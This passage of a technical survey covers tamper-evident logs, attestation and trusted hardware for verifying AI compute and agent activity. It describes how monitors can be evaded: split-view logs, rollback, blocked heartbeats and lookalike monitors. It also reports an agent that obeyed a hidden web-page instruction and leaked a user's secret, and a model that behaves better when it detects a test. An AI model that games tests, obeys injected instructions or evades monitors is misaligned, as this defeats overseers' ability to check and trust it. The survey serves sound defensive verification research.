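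An AI operator that keeps a private log would need outside witnesses. Mih (2026) proposed a format in August 2026 in which the operator keeps the log and witnesses keep or countersign its signed roots. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a log of an AI policy filter's decisions with signed receipts and Merkle trees, but without witnesses. The paper acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key could still maintain two histories, and that the design doesn't address rollback to an older valid copy.

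A ledger inside trusted hardware relies on the processor instead of outside parties. In the system that Paccagnella and colleagues built, an isolated area of the processor hashes each log event as it occurs and signs the hashes when an auditor asks. Each machine on the network has the same protected area, so the machines also audit each other at random. The protection depends on the security of the hardware, which is in the operator's building.

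Even if the hardware works as designed, an administrator may be able to roll the log back to an earlier state. The protected area has little memory, so it stores encrypted data on the ordinary disk, where an administrator can replace it with an older copy. A hardware counter that only goes up can reveal the swap, but such counters wear out after roughly a million updates. If the building's monitor advanced the counter for every job record, the counter would last about a day. With one update an hour, it would last more than a century, but the operator could then discard up to the last hour of records undetected.

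### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A browser trusts a website's identity because a company called a certificate authority has signed its certificate. If an authority signs one for the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. According to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021), such certificates usually went unnoticed before Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Site owners can now search the logs for certificates they never ordered, and several authorities have lost browsers' trust as a result.

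When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, which Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* calls the maximum merge delay. Chrome and Apple's browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with promises from enough approved logs. The operator regularly signs and publishes the root of its Merkle tree. Anyone can download the entries, calculate the root and compare it with the published one.

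Ayer runs a service that does this. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, it raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The root that the service calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries differed from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. DigiCert then reported that a single bit had flipped before it signed the root. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) reported that Google's own checks had also found the problem. O'Brien found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and mentioned faulty hardware or cosmic rays as possible causes.

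DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed either to find a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is infeasible, or to sign a second root for the same number of entries, which would have looked exactly like tampering. Chrome stopped treating the log as current on 21 July. Web users noticed nothing, because each certificate carries promises from at least two logs.

Outsiders could also test DigiCert's explanation. Ayer took the correct hash of the entry, flipped each of its bits in turn, and found one of the results in the tree. An operator that had swapped one entry for another could not have passed this test, because the hashes of two different entries would differ in about half their bits. An AI operator that blames a mismatch on a fault should also have to give an explanation that outsiders can test, where the alleged fault allows it.

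In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log's use. Four resembled fraud because the log had signed contradictory roots. One operator had reused a log's key for a test log, another had botched a recovery, and two logs failed because an operator had connected a test log to the live system's storage. Ayer's list of causes includes one security compromise but no operator that set out to rewrite its log.

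Contradictory roots therefore prove that something went wrong, but not that anyone meant to cheat. On the web this hardly matters, because browsers can retire the log and rely on others. A data centre with only one log has no other to fall back on, and its verifier would have to decide whether to accuse the operator. It would be safer for the monitor to write each record to two logs on separate systems, so that if an accident damages one, the other still has a good copy.

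Broken promises were more common than contradictory roots. In six cases, a log's operator signed a promise to include a certificate but never included it. Ayer recommends that operators sign nothing until a root covering the new entry is safely stored. When Let's Encrypt (2025), a free certificate authority, announced the end of its older logs, it explained that the web's logs are moving to a design that removes the merge delay. Valsorda, who designed the format Let's Encrypt adopted, says that in other newer logs the reader's software checks an inclusion proof instead of accepting a promise, and protection against split views is stronger.

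Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities have a strong reason to log everything, because a certificate is of little use if browsers reject it. Since June 2026, DigiCert has logged even its test certificates because Google's rules for Chrome require it. AI developers lack this incentive, because a training run produces the same model whether or not anyone logs it.

### Write-once storage and blockchains

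A hash can't restore a deleted record, and Schneier and Kelsey say only hardware can prevent deletion. Their examples are writable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts. They recall that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

A write-once disk stops the operator from changing what is on it, but the operator can still write a second disk with more favorable records and throw the first one away. Commercial write-once systems also rely on their own software and hardware working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach note in their slides. Paccagnella and colleagues call these systems costly, although the industry considers them good practice.

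These weaknesses matter less if the verifier also holds the roots, because a substituted disk will not match them. Merkle trees suit write-once storage well because the hash at the top of a branch never changes once the branch is full. The remaining risk is that the operator destroys the disk, and only a copy outside the building protects against that.

Anchoring in a blockchain means placing a root in a public ledger that thousands of independent computers copy. One transaction can cover any number of records. Once the network has added more blocks after the entry, changing it would require overpowering the network, so the operator can't backdate a root or later deny it. Anchoring is most useful for an agreement between two governments that can't settle on a single witness, since neither has to trust the other's choice.

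The drawbacks of anchoring a log in Bitcoin are mostly practical. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for several blocks before relying on an entry. The building's monitor writes some 7,000 records in ten minutes. The parties also have to pay fees and depend on a network they don't control. An operator can anchor the roots of two different logs, so readers have to agree in advance which series of transactions counts. A private blockchain offers less protection, because an operator that runs most of its computers can rewrite it.

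A regulator that receives a signed root every minute and stores it safely gains little from anchoring the roots in a blockchain. The regulator can detect any later change to the log by checking it against the stored roots, and the operator's signature shows where each root came from. Anchoring adds independent evidence of the date, which could matter if the regulator came under suspicion.

### What it costs

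Securing job records takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, while the building's monitor writes about twelve. The load becomes serious if the verifier wants to log what the programs on each machine do, because an operating system can handle hundreds of thousands of their requests every second.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared their system, Nitro, with earlier ones at this level of detail. QuickLog2, which they consider the best earlier tamper-evident system, added 16 to 895 per cent to the processor time of the programs it recorded. In seven stress tests it lost 31 to 98 per cent of the log data because it could not keep up. Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent, and its overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in more ordinary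 use.

Lost records matter as much as speed, because an operator whose logger drops most of its records under load has an innocent explanation for any missing record. Zhao and colleagues found that adding cryptography to an existing fast logger, eAudit, raised its losses from at most 5 per cent to between 10 and 52 per cent. Their system, Nitro, did better because they designed the logging and the cryptography together and let each processor core sign its own entries.

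*Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, describes WinSeal, which sends records to a remote server within 10 milliseconds, before most intruders could erase them. Mishra and Sekar tested attacks on three recent Linux flaws, and all gained full control in less than 15 milliseconds. The eAudit logging system, by comparison, could leave records exposed for close to 100 milliseconds, and for several seconds on a lightly loaded machine. WinSeal's total overhead was 9.5 per cent, or 15 per cent with cryptographic tags that reveal tampering. It can still check later records after losing a few, which some earlier systems could not.

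Nitro and WinSeal protect records made before a break-in, and Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker controls the machine when logging begins. These systems would help an operator that wants to protect its records from intruders or from its own AI agents. A verifier guarding against the operator itself still needs outside commitments, however fast the logger is.

Beshane measured how much a system slows down when it waits for each record to reach the disk before allowing the action the record describes. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it could keep records in memory for a while, but only about 242 when it had to wait for the disk each time. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took less than a tenth of a second.

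A power cut erases records that are still in memory, and in the example the operator controls the power. The monitor should therefore use the slower setting, which can still handle twenty times the building's average load.

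## How can an outsider notice a missing record or a monitor that has stopped?

If a power cut erases the last few records, the log is shorter but still passes every hash and signature check. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example in which a policy service, which decides what an AI agent may do, allows the agent to refund a customer 450 dollars. The agent pays the refund, and a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. An auditor who later asks who authorised the refund finds no record of it and no sign that a record is missing.

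Shaw deliberately caused this kind of loss by setting a database to report records as saved before they reached the disk, then crashing it in five test runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, yet all five hash chains still passed verification.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A verifier who holds a recent root would notice if entries covered by that root disappeared, but the root can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Financial auditors likewise check whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) separately from whether the books include every event (completeness).

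*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log written by the monitored party can't establish that it is complete. Two possible histories of the same month could differ only in that the agent took a forbidden action in one of them and left it out of its log. The two logs would be identical, so any rule that reads only the log would give the same verdict on both, and "compliant" would be wrong for one of them. A sound rule could return at most "undetermined". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because the omitted action changes none of them.

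Usually only the software that runs an AI agent, often called a harness, writes the agent's log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) examined sixteen harnesses and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. The chain passed verification in all 28, although the harness had left out a reply from the AI model in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half.

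Harnesses also lose records when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply and records neither the reply nor the refusal. Dai and colleagues found replies missing, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs, even though the logs looked complete and orderly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Its guarantee covers only the events that reach the recorder.

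### Numbering the records

The easiest way to make missing records noticeable is to number them. If the verifier receives records 41 and 43 but not 42, a record is missing. The verifier also needs to know the latest number, because an operator that withholds the last hundred thousand records of the day leaves no gap among the others. The monitor can regularly send a signed count to provide it.

Sequence numbers can't reveal a job that never reached the monitor, because nothing gave it a number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect by simulating losses from AI agents' logs and estimating the true number of actions from the surviving sequence numbers. The estimate's 95 per cent range contained the true number about 94 per cent of the time when records disappeared one by one, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when a twentieth of the actions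 bypassed the counter, and never when records disappeared in blocks of twelve. A signed count would have removed the need to estimate how many records were lost at the end, but no count can reveal actions that bypass the counter.

### Comparing with someone else's record

An action that bypasses the monitor may still leave a trace with another party. In an illustrative case from Zhao, an agent's signed log has only valid signatures and shows three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The extra email doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule, since a person may have used the same account, but the auditor now knows to ask about it.

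Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison on AI agents. They kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the AI model, and of every process the harness started. Anything the log lacked was an omission, and any log entry without a match in the ledger was an invention or a change. The comparison exposed all 28 of the false logs that the hash chain had accepted. In a later test, with every rule fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. Reading the log alone, even carefully, works much less well. In an earlier set of runs, one AI examiner noticed about half of the alterations this way, and a panel of people noticed 37 per cent.

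Whoever ran the test machines could have rewritten the ledger too. But the company that supplied the AI model had kept its own copies of all 708 requests and replies in the later test, and these matched the ledger exactly. When a deployer rents its model from another company, that company can therefore keep records the deployer can't alter, but a developer that runs its own model on its own chips has no supplier to do this.

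In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes making such records routine. Each outside service that an agent calls would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The cryptography adds about half a millisecond per call. But an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted where nobody issues receipts. A log keeper could also hand over only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted the scheme and that services have little reason to.

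Even if every log is incomplete, their overlap can be used to estimate how many jobs all of them missed. Suppose one log holds 900 jobs and another holds 800, with 720 in both. The first log recorded 720 of the second log's 800 jobs, or 90 per cent. If the two logs miss jobs independently, the first log's 900 jobs are also 90 per cent of all jobs, so there were 1,000. The logs together hold 980, which leaves 20 that neither recorded. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

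Theodoro tried a version of this on a live system while repeatedly killing the software that delivered its logs. The estimate combined two logs with the state the agents left the system in. Its 95 per cent range contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs, or 269 of 300 if the discarded runs count as failures. Without that final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277, because the same outages had affected both logs.

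The method works better for accidental losses than for cheating. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the losses by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the end state. The success rate fell to 19 per cent, with no sign in the results that anything was wrong. A monitored party that hides only its forbidden jobs would cause this kind of selective loss.

### No action without a record

A comparison finds a missing record after the action has taken place. Under commit-before-act, the action can't go ahead until its record is safe.

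Beshane explains that a system that answers before saving the record can't guarantee that the record will survive a crash in between. Each of the prototype's signed receipts therefore shows whether the record has reached the disk. If it has, the record should survive a crash. Whoever holds the receipt can demand to see the record, and an operator that can't produce it has to explain why.

The prototype also avoids hiding lost records when it restarts. It discards a half-written final record, but it will not open a log with a damaged record or a missing record number. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of moving on to the next number. These safeguards still depend on the disk having done what it reports.

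Waiting for the disk slowed the prototype more than a hundredfold, and adding worker threads did not help. The prototype has to number records one at a time, so going from one thread to eight raised the median wait from 4 to 32 milliseconds. Recovering a log of 100,000 records took about a second.

Shaw tested a similar policy service under thirteen kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen databases, full disks and broken network connections. Over 70 runs, the service refused 29,166 of 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned was in the log. But in 287 cases the log held a decision that never reached the client, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client would normally have given up. An entry in such a log therefore shows that the service allowed an action but doesn't prove that the action happened.

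Saving the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, the service could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer before delays grew, enough for the example building's twelve records a second. Distance is a bigger problem. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, the service delivered only about one decision a second, because each record needed several exchanges and the others had to wait. A verifier abroad therefore could not approve the building's jobs one by one. But most jobs can wait a second before starting, so the monitor could group the new records and send the verifier a single root to confirm for all of them.

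These tests assumed an honest operator. At times, no signed checkpoint yet covered several hundred of the newest entries, so a dishonest administrator could have deleted them.

### CORDE: a ledger the provider cannot quietly edit

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE (Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement), a system that applies commit-before-act to a party with something to hide. Users give private information to a provider's AI agent, and the provider is the monitored party. The information must stay inside the protected system unless the system first records what it is about to send out.

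CORDE has two services, each in its own hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The inference service runs the AI model and the agent, and the ledger service keeps the records. The provider operates both. If the agent needs to search the web for a user, three things happen in order:

1. The inference service sends the ledger a declaration containing the user's identity, the exact text of the search, the recipient and the reason.
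2. The ledger gives the declaration the next number in that user's series, commits it and sends a confirmation.
3. The inference service sends the search, which must match the declaration in content and recipient.

If no confirmation arrives, the search does not go out. The function that sends data accepts only values that the ledger has confirmed, and accepts each one only once. An automatic check looks for code in the agent program that could get around this rule. The check does not cover the software that runs the AI model, so users have to trust that software not to send anything out.

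The provider might try to run two copies of the ledger, sending declarations to one and showing users the other. Both copies would run the right software, so checking the software would not expose this split view. CORDE therefore identifies the ledger by a key. The ledger service creates a key pair when it starts and never releases the private key. Each copy of the inference service works with only one ledger key for as long as it runs.

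Before sending any data, the user checks a signed hardware report of the software the inference service has loaded, and checks which ledger key the service uses. When the user later asks for the records, the signatures on them must trace back to that key. The ledger also holds the keys to stored conversations and releases them only to inference services that report to it, so the provider can't reopen an old conversation under a different ledger.

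To check for missing records, the user sends the ledger a fresh random number. The ledger signs it together with the sequence number of the user's latest declaration. If that is 212, the user needs valid records 1 to 212. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an answer it saved when the latest declaration was number 150.

In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The agent followed a hidden instruction on the café's web page and sent the secret to an outside address, but its reply to the user gave only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the declaration contained the full text of the request, including the secret, so the user could discover what had happened.

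Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Over 723 tasks, the average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 per cent. The increase was small because the AI model took up nearly all of that time. Each declaration took 43 milliseconds, which would greatly slow a system whose actions take only a few milliseconds. All 13,402 tool requests that arrived at the outside servers matched a declaration.

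The guarantee assumes that the TEE hardware works, that someone the users trust has reviewed the software, and that the provider avoids any cheating users could detect. The provider can still destroy the ledger, which runs on three machines and can't recover if too many of them fail at once. Users could then no longer retrieve their records, but they would get an error instead of a false record. Shiina and colleagues expect a provider that depends on its users' trust to avoid causing such errors, though they acknowledge that users may not be able to tell sabotage from an accidental crash.

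That expectation is reasonable for a company with many customers who can leave. It is less reasonable for the operator of the AI building, who might accept one unexplained crash to get a forbidden model. The building could use the same design by requiring a ledger to confirm each job's record before the job starts. This would control only the chips that wait for the confirmation, not any undeclared ones.

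### Heartbeats and false alarms

A destroyed ledger or an unplugged monitor sends nothing, so the verifier needs to know when to expect a message. A heartbeat is a signed message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. It can also include the latest root and the number of records so far, which lets the verifier detect records missing from the end of the ledger. If the monitor has to sign a fresh random number from the verifier each time, nobody can prepare heartbeats in advance. Heartbeats show only that the device is on, because a monitor that detects nothing can still send valid ones.

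Suppose each of the building's 10,000 chips has its own monitor, which sends one heartbeat a minute, and each message independently has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in the network. The network then loses about 14 messages a day from each monitor, far too many for each loss to raise an alarm. If the verifier waits for three losses in a row, the chance of a false alarm at any given minute is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, each monitor causes about 0.5 false alarms, so 10,000 monitors cause about 5,000 a year, or 14 a day.

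Other rules give very different numbers. The last column shows how many heartbeats an operator could block indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

| Alarm after | False alarms per monitor a year | Across 10,000 monitors | Share an operator could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 losses in a row | 52 | 520,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 losses in a row | 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 in 3 |
| 4 losses in a row | 0.005 | 50 | 3 in 4 |
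| 3 losses out of 5 | 3 | 30,000 | 2 in 5 |

The rule in the last row comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, where the monitor raises an alarm if three of five consecutive readings look wrong. The verifier can combine a rule for long silences with a daily limit on lost messages. An alarm at 35 lost messages would add only about ten false alarms a year across the building, and would catch, within the first hour, an operator that blocked two of every three messages.

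All of these figures depend on messages being lost independently, which isn't the case in real networks. When a router fails, every message through it is lost until someone repairs it. If the network still loses 1 per cent of messages overall, but in ten-minute outages, each monitor has about 526 outages a year, and every outage raises an alarm. That is a thousand times as many false alarms as independent losses would cause at the same rate. A single failed router could also block messages from all 10,000 monitors at once, which would practically never happen if losses were independent.

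This gives a dishonest operator an excuse. If monitors in honestly run buildings regularly go silent for ten minutes because of router problems, another such silence doesn't prove tampering, even though the operator owns the router and could have caused it. A second monitor on the same router hardly helps, for the same reason that Theodoro's two logs revealed so little about what both had missed.

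The verifier can learn more once the connection returns. If only the network failed, the monitor kept working and can send the numbered records it stored in the meantime. If the monitor itself was off, it has no records from that period to send. The operator may then blame a power cut, but the electricity company will know whether there was one in the area, and a power cut should also have stopped the chips.

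### Should the work stop when the monitor does?

A fail-open rule lets the monitored activity continue when the monitor stops. Ships, for example, can sail with their AIS tracking transmitters off. A fail-closed rule requires the activity to stop as well. When a methane monitor in a US coal mine fails, it cuts power to the mining machine.

Fail-open puts the risk on the people the monitor is meant to protect, because anything may happen during the gap. It is also the common choice in software. The policy service that Shaw tested fails open by default, even for agents whose rules it is meant to enforce, so a deployer that never changes the setting may have less protection than it thinks. In this mode, an action that goes ahead without a decision leaves a marker in a local file. The markers worked in Shaw's tests, but a dishonest deployer could delete the file, which is stored on the deployer's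 side.

Under a fail-closed rule, every fault disrupts work for the operator and its customers. With 14 false alarms a day, a building that stopped all its chips each time would get little done, so the rule should stop only the chip whose monitor is silent. The disruption also gives people a reason to bypass the monitor, as happened at Upper Big Branch.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the activity. A training run can continue later from its last saved copy, so an interruption wastes money and some computing time. Cutting the power to a mine's coal-cutting machine makes the mine safer, but cutting the power to the ventilation fans could kill the miners. If its monitor fails, an AI system that controls the fans should therefore keep running or hand over to a simpler controller or a person.

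A fail-closed design also lets anyone who can interrupt the monitor stop the work, including a competitor or a hostile government. Delaying its messages may be enough. When Shaw delayed messages to and from the database by 50 milliseconds each way, only about 12 per cent of the requests made during the fault got a decision. If a treaty required the verifier to confirm every job, the verifier could shut down the building by not answering, so it matters who may authorise a shutdown.

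A grace period reduces this danger. The chips could keep working for a day while the monitor stores its records and the operator repairs the fault. If a forbidden training run would take the whole building eight weeks, one unmonitored day would allow less than 2 per cent of it. The agreement would also have to limit the total number of grace days, because 56 of them would be enough to complete the run.

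The third option is to let the work continue and penalize the operator for gaps it can't explain. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record has a gap, and a penalty places that uncertainty on the party that controls the power and the network. For example, if an agreement limits how much training an operator may do, the verifier could count every unwatched chip-hour as training. A three-week gap would use up about five million chip-hours of the operator's allowance. The verifier would not have to prove intent, and the operator would have a good reason to install a spare monitor and a second connection.

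Such a rule punishes honest operators with poor networks, just as a fine for every silent transmitter would punish tuna boats hiding from pirates. It deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If an operator can explain away half of its gaps, the penalty for each of the others has to be more than twice what it gains from a gap. For a company that expects a forbidden model to be worth billions, or a government that wants one for its military, there may be no realistic penalty high enough, and the verifier would have to insist on a fail-closed system.

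## How can a computer prove what it is running to someone who distrusts its owner?

If a monitor goes silent, the verifier knows to ask why. An operator could avoid this by replacing the monitor with a lookalike program that sends every heartbeat on time and numbers its records without a gap, but leaves out the forbidden jobs. A verifier who is off-site can't inspect the program and has little reason to trust the operator's assurance that nothing has changed. Remote attestation provides evidence from the machine's hardware instead. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to access.

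### One round of attestation

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles that many later designs use. The last column applies them to the building with 10,000 AI chips.

| Role | Task | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The machine that runs the monitor |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and key | The chip's manufacturer |
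| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | Whoever publishes the monitor program |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The regulator, or a firm it hires |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

The preparation happens in the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A round of attestation then has four steps:

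1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and so on up to the monitor. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurements together with the random number.
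4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the expected values.

Without the signature check, the operator could forge a report on any laptop. Without the random number, it could start the approved monitor once, save the report and replay it after installing something else. Without expected values, the report would show that some program was running but not which one.

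The random number shows that the signature is recent, but not when the measurements were made. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have produced them long before signing them, and that its state can change immediately afterwards. A report signed today may describe software that the machine loaded three weeks ago. The verifier therefore has to repeat the exchange and decide how old a result it will accept.

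The verifier also has to get the expected values from somewhere. If the monitor's source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, the verifier can compile it and calculate the hash. Otherwise, the verifier has to rely on a list of expected values that someone else keeps. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, warns of a conflict of interest if the agency under scrutiny keeps that list, and prefers an independent body such as a regulator.

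### Tying the log to the approved monitor

An attested machine can still hold a forged log, so the verifier needs a way to link the log to the machine. Bicakci's design uses a signing key for this. When the protected program starts, it generates a new key pair, and the hardware's signed report certifies the public key. The private key stays inside the program. Anyone who trusts the report can then trust that a record with a matching signature came from the approved program. CORDE's ledger uses the same method.

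This fills the gap in Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme, which failed if the operator copied the starting key on the first day. Here the operator never has the key. The operator can install an altered monitor that generates its own key, but the report for that key will contain the wrong measurement. If the key exists only in memory, the monitor must generate a new one after a restart and have it attested again, so the operator can't restart the machine without the verifier noticing.

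The report can also cover the log's contents. *PS-UIE* (2026) describes a monitor that adds the hash of each record to a protected register, and the hardware includes the register's value in its signed report. Software can add to such a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the hardware in effect keeps the latest value of a hash chain. The verifier recalculates the chain from the exported log and compares the result with the signed value.

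*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) applies a similar method to signed records of AI agents' actions. Testing the whole process also exposed a gap in how Project Veraison, open-source software for verifiers, handled the random number, which shows that a verifier's software can fail to properly carry out a check the protocol requires.

### Protected memory on processors and GPUs

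A valid report would be of little use if an administrator could change the monitor's memory a second later. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to prevent this. Intel's SGX protects an area of memory belonging to a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so existing software can run inside it with little change. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives.

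AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has extended the protection to these chips. In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU encrypts its link to the main processor and produces its own signed report. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt traffic between GPUs in the same machine. The verifier has to check both the processor's report and the GPU's, because a genuine protected processor could otherwise pass its work to an unprotected GPU.

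Running only the monitor in a TEE adds little overhead, but the monitor then sees only what the unprotected part of the machine, which the operator controls, passes to it. If the AI job runs in the TEE too, the monitor can hash the program and data as the job loads them, though this may slow the job down.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

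| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering users, one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering users, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering users, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering users, eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Answering users, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |

The calculations ran at almost full speed, and communication caused the delays. Sending a GPU one command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common program sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of that delay. Encryption also slowed traffic between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't recover this loss. Training slows more because its GPUs exchange so much data.

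If the training figures held for the whole building, the operator would lose the output of roughly 1,000 to 1,200 of its 10,000 chips. The loss could be larger, because the building would contain 1,250 machines of this size and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different machines normally use. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines.

### Testing one model and serving another

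A company could submit a cautious AI model for a safety test and then offer the public a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to tie a test result to the model that people later use. This doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the auditor to reveal the test questions.

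1. The developer and the auditor each check the report from a newly started TEE. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
2. The TEE runs the test and publishes a single overall result in a public log, with a signed report that covers the result and the hashes of the model, program and questions.
3. A TEE that serves users fetches this entry and loads a model only if its hash matches. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its test result, the user's question and the answer.

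The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. In a test of toxic language, it gave toxic answers in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent for the uncompressed model.

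The enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the GPU produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this matches the ratio without the enclave; with it, the ratio is nearly 50. Schnabl and colleagues expected that protected GPUs might reduce the ratio to about five, and the Blackwell measurements suggest it could now be much lower.

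Everyone has to trust the TEE's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each verifier choose which report to believe, but a flaw in any one TEE could then expose the weights and the questions. The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a certificate that the compressed model was made from the full one, though the two can perform differently, as the scores above show.

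This method would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road. Similarly, an AI model that detects a test and behaves better during it has the same hash in the test and in public use. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training the model on them, but the model may still recognize them as test questions.

### When the program itself is secret

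A hash identifies a program without showing what the program does. If the program is secret, the verifier can't calculate the expected hash or inspect the code, and has to take the developer's word for both. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes replacing the developer's word with two certificates from two openly inspectable programs running in TEEs.

The first program compiles the secret source code and certifies that source code with hash *S* produced a program with hash *B*. The second program runs security checks on the source code and certifies the results for hash *S*. When a machine later attests that it is running the program with hash *B*, the verifier can trace *B* to *S* and *S* to the results without seeing any of the code. A secret AI model needs no compiling, so the second program could test the weights directly, for example by measuring how well the model resists hostile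 instructions hidden in documents.

Imamura has built only a small part of this. The prototype runs in an Intel SGX enclave, where it checks a script's syntax, scans the script with a security tool called Bandit and produces a signed certificate of the results.

A developer could run many checks and show the verifier only the favorable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that verifiers say in advance which checks they require. The developer should also not host the certifying machines, since someone with physical access may be able to forge their reports.

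The same method could help with a monitor that has secret rules. An operator can learn to avoid published rules for flagging suspicious jobs, but if the regulator keeps the rules secret, the operator may worry that the monitor is copying its customers' data. A certified check of the monitor's code could give the operator some assurance about what data leaves the building without revealing the rules.

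### Claims about how a model was trained

A test result describes a finished model, but an agreement between governments may restrict how developers train models. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to data preparation, training, evaluation and conversations with users. The prototype uses Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Each report names the operation and includes hashes of its inputs and outputs. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, these are the original model, the data, the settings and the new model.

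Reports can be linked. For example, one might show that model B came from fine-tuning model A on a certain dataset, and the next might show that model B wrote a certain answer.

Large training datasets don't fit into protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls. If the monitor hashed the dataset once at the start, the operator could change records before the training program read them. Training programs also read records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for each order. The system therefore hashes each record *d* as the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the hashes:

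*M* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

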